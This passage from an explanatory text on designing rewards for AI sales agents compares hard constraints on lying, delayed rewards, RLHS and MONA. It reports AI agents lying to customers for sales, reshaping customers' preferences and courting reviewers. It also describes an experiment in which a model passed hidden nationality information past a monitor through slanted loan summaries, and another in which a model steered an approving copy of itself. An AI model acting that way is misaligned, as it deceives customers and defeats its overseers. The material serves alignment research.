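A hard constraint rules out a lie however much it would earn, whereas a large enough sale can outweigh a penalty for lying. Wei and colleagues use such a constraint to define aligned persuasion as achieving the largest change in belief while keeping an alignment score above a minimum. The travel company could apply one by checking every claim about a hotel against its database and blocking any message that contradicts the data.

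The constraint stops only the lies that the check catches. If the check misses one lie in ten and the agent can try again after each blocked message, a lie gets through within three attempts 27% of the time, assuming the misses are independent. The company could reduce this risk by ending the conversation or bringing in a person after the first blocked message.

Rules that a program can apply reliably tend to be narrow. The audit instructions in *IB-RL* (2026), written for car sales calls, tell the auditing model not to relax its standards just because the customer eventually agreed. But they cover only conflicts with known facts, and exclude exaggeration, incomplete answers and repeated pushing. A broader rule would catch more misconduct but also block more honest messages. For example, a rule against repeated pushing might block a reasonable follow-up question that would pass a factual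 check.

### Measuring the outcome later

The designer can also delay the reward. Suppose it is 1 only if the customer still has the booking a month later. If 5% of truthfully informed customers cancel and 30% of misled ones do, the expected reward is $0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.475$ for truthful selling and $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$ for misleading selling. With the 5% rate fixed, truthful selling has the higher expected reward whenever more than about 21% of misled customers cancel.

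This keeps the full incentive to ask useful questions, and may strengthen it, since a trip that suits the customer is less likely to be cancelled. But the designer gets feedback more slowly, and illness, weather and changes of plan make it noisier. It also doesn't discourage lies that customers never discover.

*RLHS* (2025) avoids waiting for the real outcome by simulating what happens next and showing it to the evaluator before they rate the advice. In three kinds of consultation, this served users better than training on immediate feedback, and the users remained satisfied. The benefit depends on the simulation including the consequences that matter.

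Waiting doesn't solve the problem of changed preferences, because the customer who now loves cruises will still approve of the trip a year later. Someone else could compare the trip with what the customer first asked for. That would discourage the agent from manipulating people's wishes, but it would also penalise an agent that gave a customer good reasons to change their mind. An outside reviewer who knows the facts can at least catch lies that the customer can't, although the agent may then learn to impress the reviewer.

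### One step at a time, with an overseer who looks ahead

MONA, short for *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, removes the agent's incentive to plan for later rewards and leaves the planning to an overseer. At each step, the agent maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful the action will be later. Nothing that happens afterwards changes the reward for that step. The agent can still learn to prepare for later turns, but only in ways the overseer understands and approves of.

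Farquhar and colleagues also tested this on loan applications. A model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then uses only the rewritten text to decide on the loan. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities, which passed nationality to the second step without alerting a monitor. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decision, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

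The cheating returned when the researchers based approval on results. They let a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary and used the copy's score as the approval. The trained model learned to write summaries that steered the copy's decision. This matters for Iterative Policy Optimization and other methods that score single responses by later outcomes, because if the outcome is a sale, a lie that tends to lead to sales gets a high score.

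Even an agent with $\gamma = 0$ will ask useful questions if the overseer can see their purpose. In the beach example, an overseer who understood the whole plan would score the question above an immediate recommendation, so the agent would ask it. But in the example of the two friends, an overseer who looked only one question ahead would prefer booking at once, and the agent would never learn to ask. The agent could explain its plan first, but that gives it another opportunity to mislead the overseer.

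The overseer must also judge more than the chance of a sale. An overseer who predicted only that chance would score the false claim about the beach at 0.6 and the truth at 0.5. MONA doesn't prevent misconduct that is rewarded within a single step, such as flattery, an example given by Farquhar and colleagues. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. Their experiments covered programming, loan decisions and a grid puzzle, so how much MONA would reduce the performance of a negotiator or a travel agent is still unknown.
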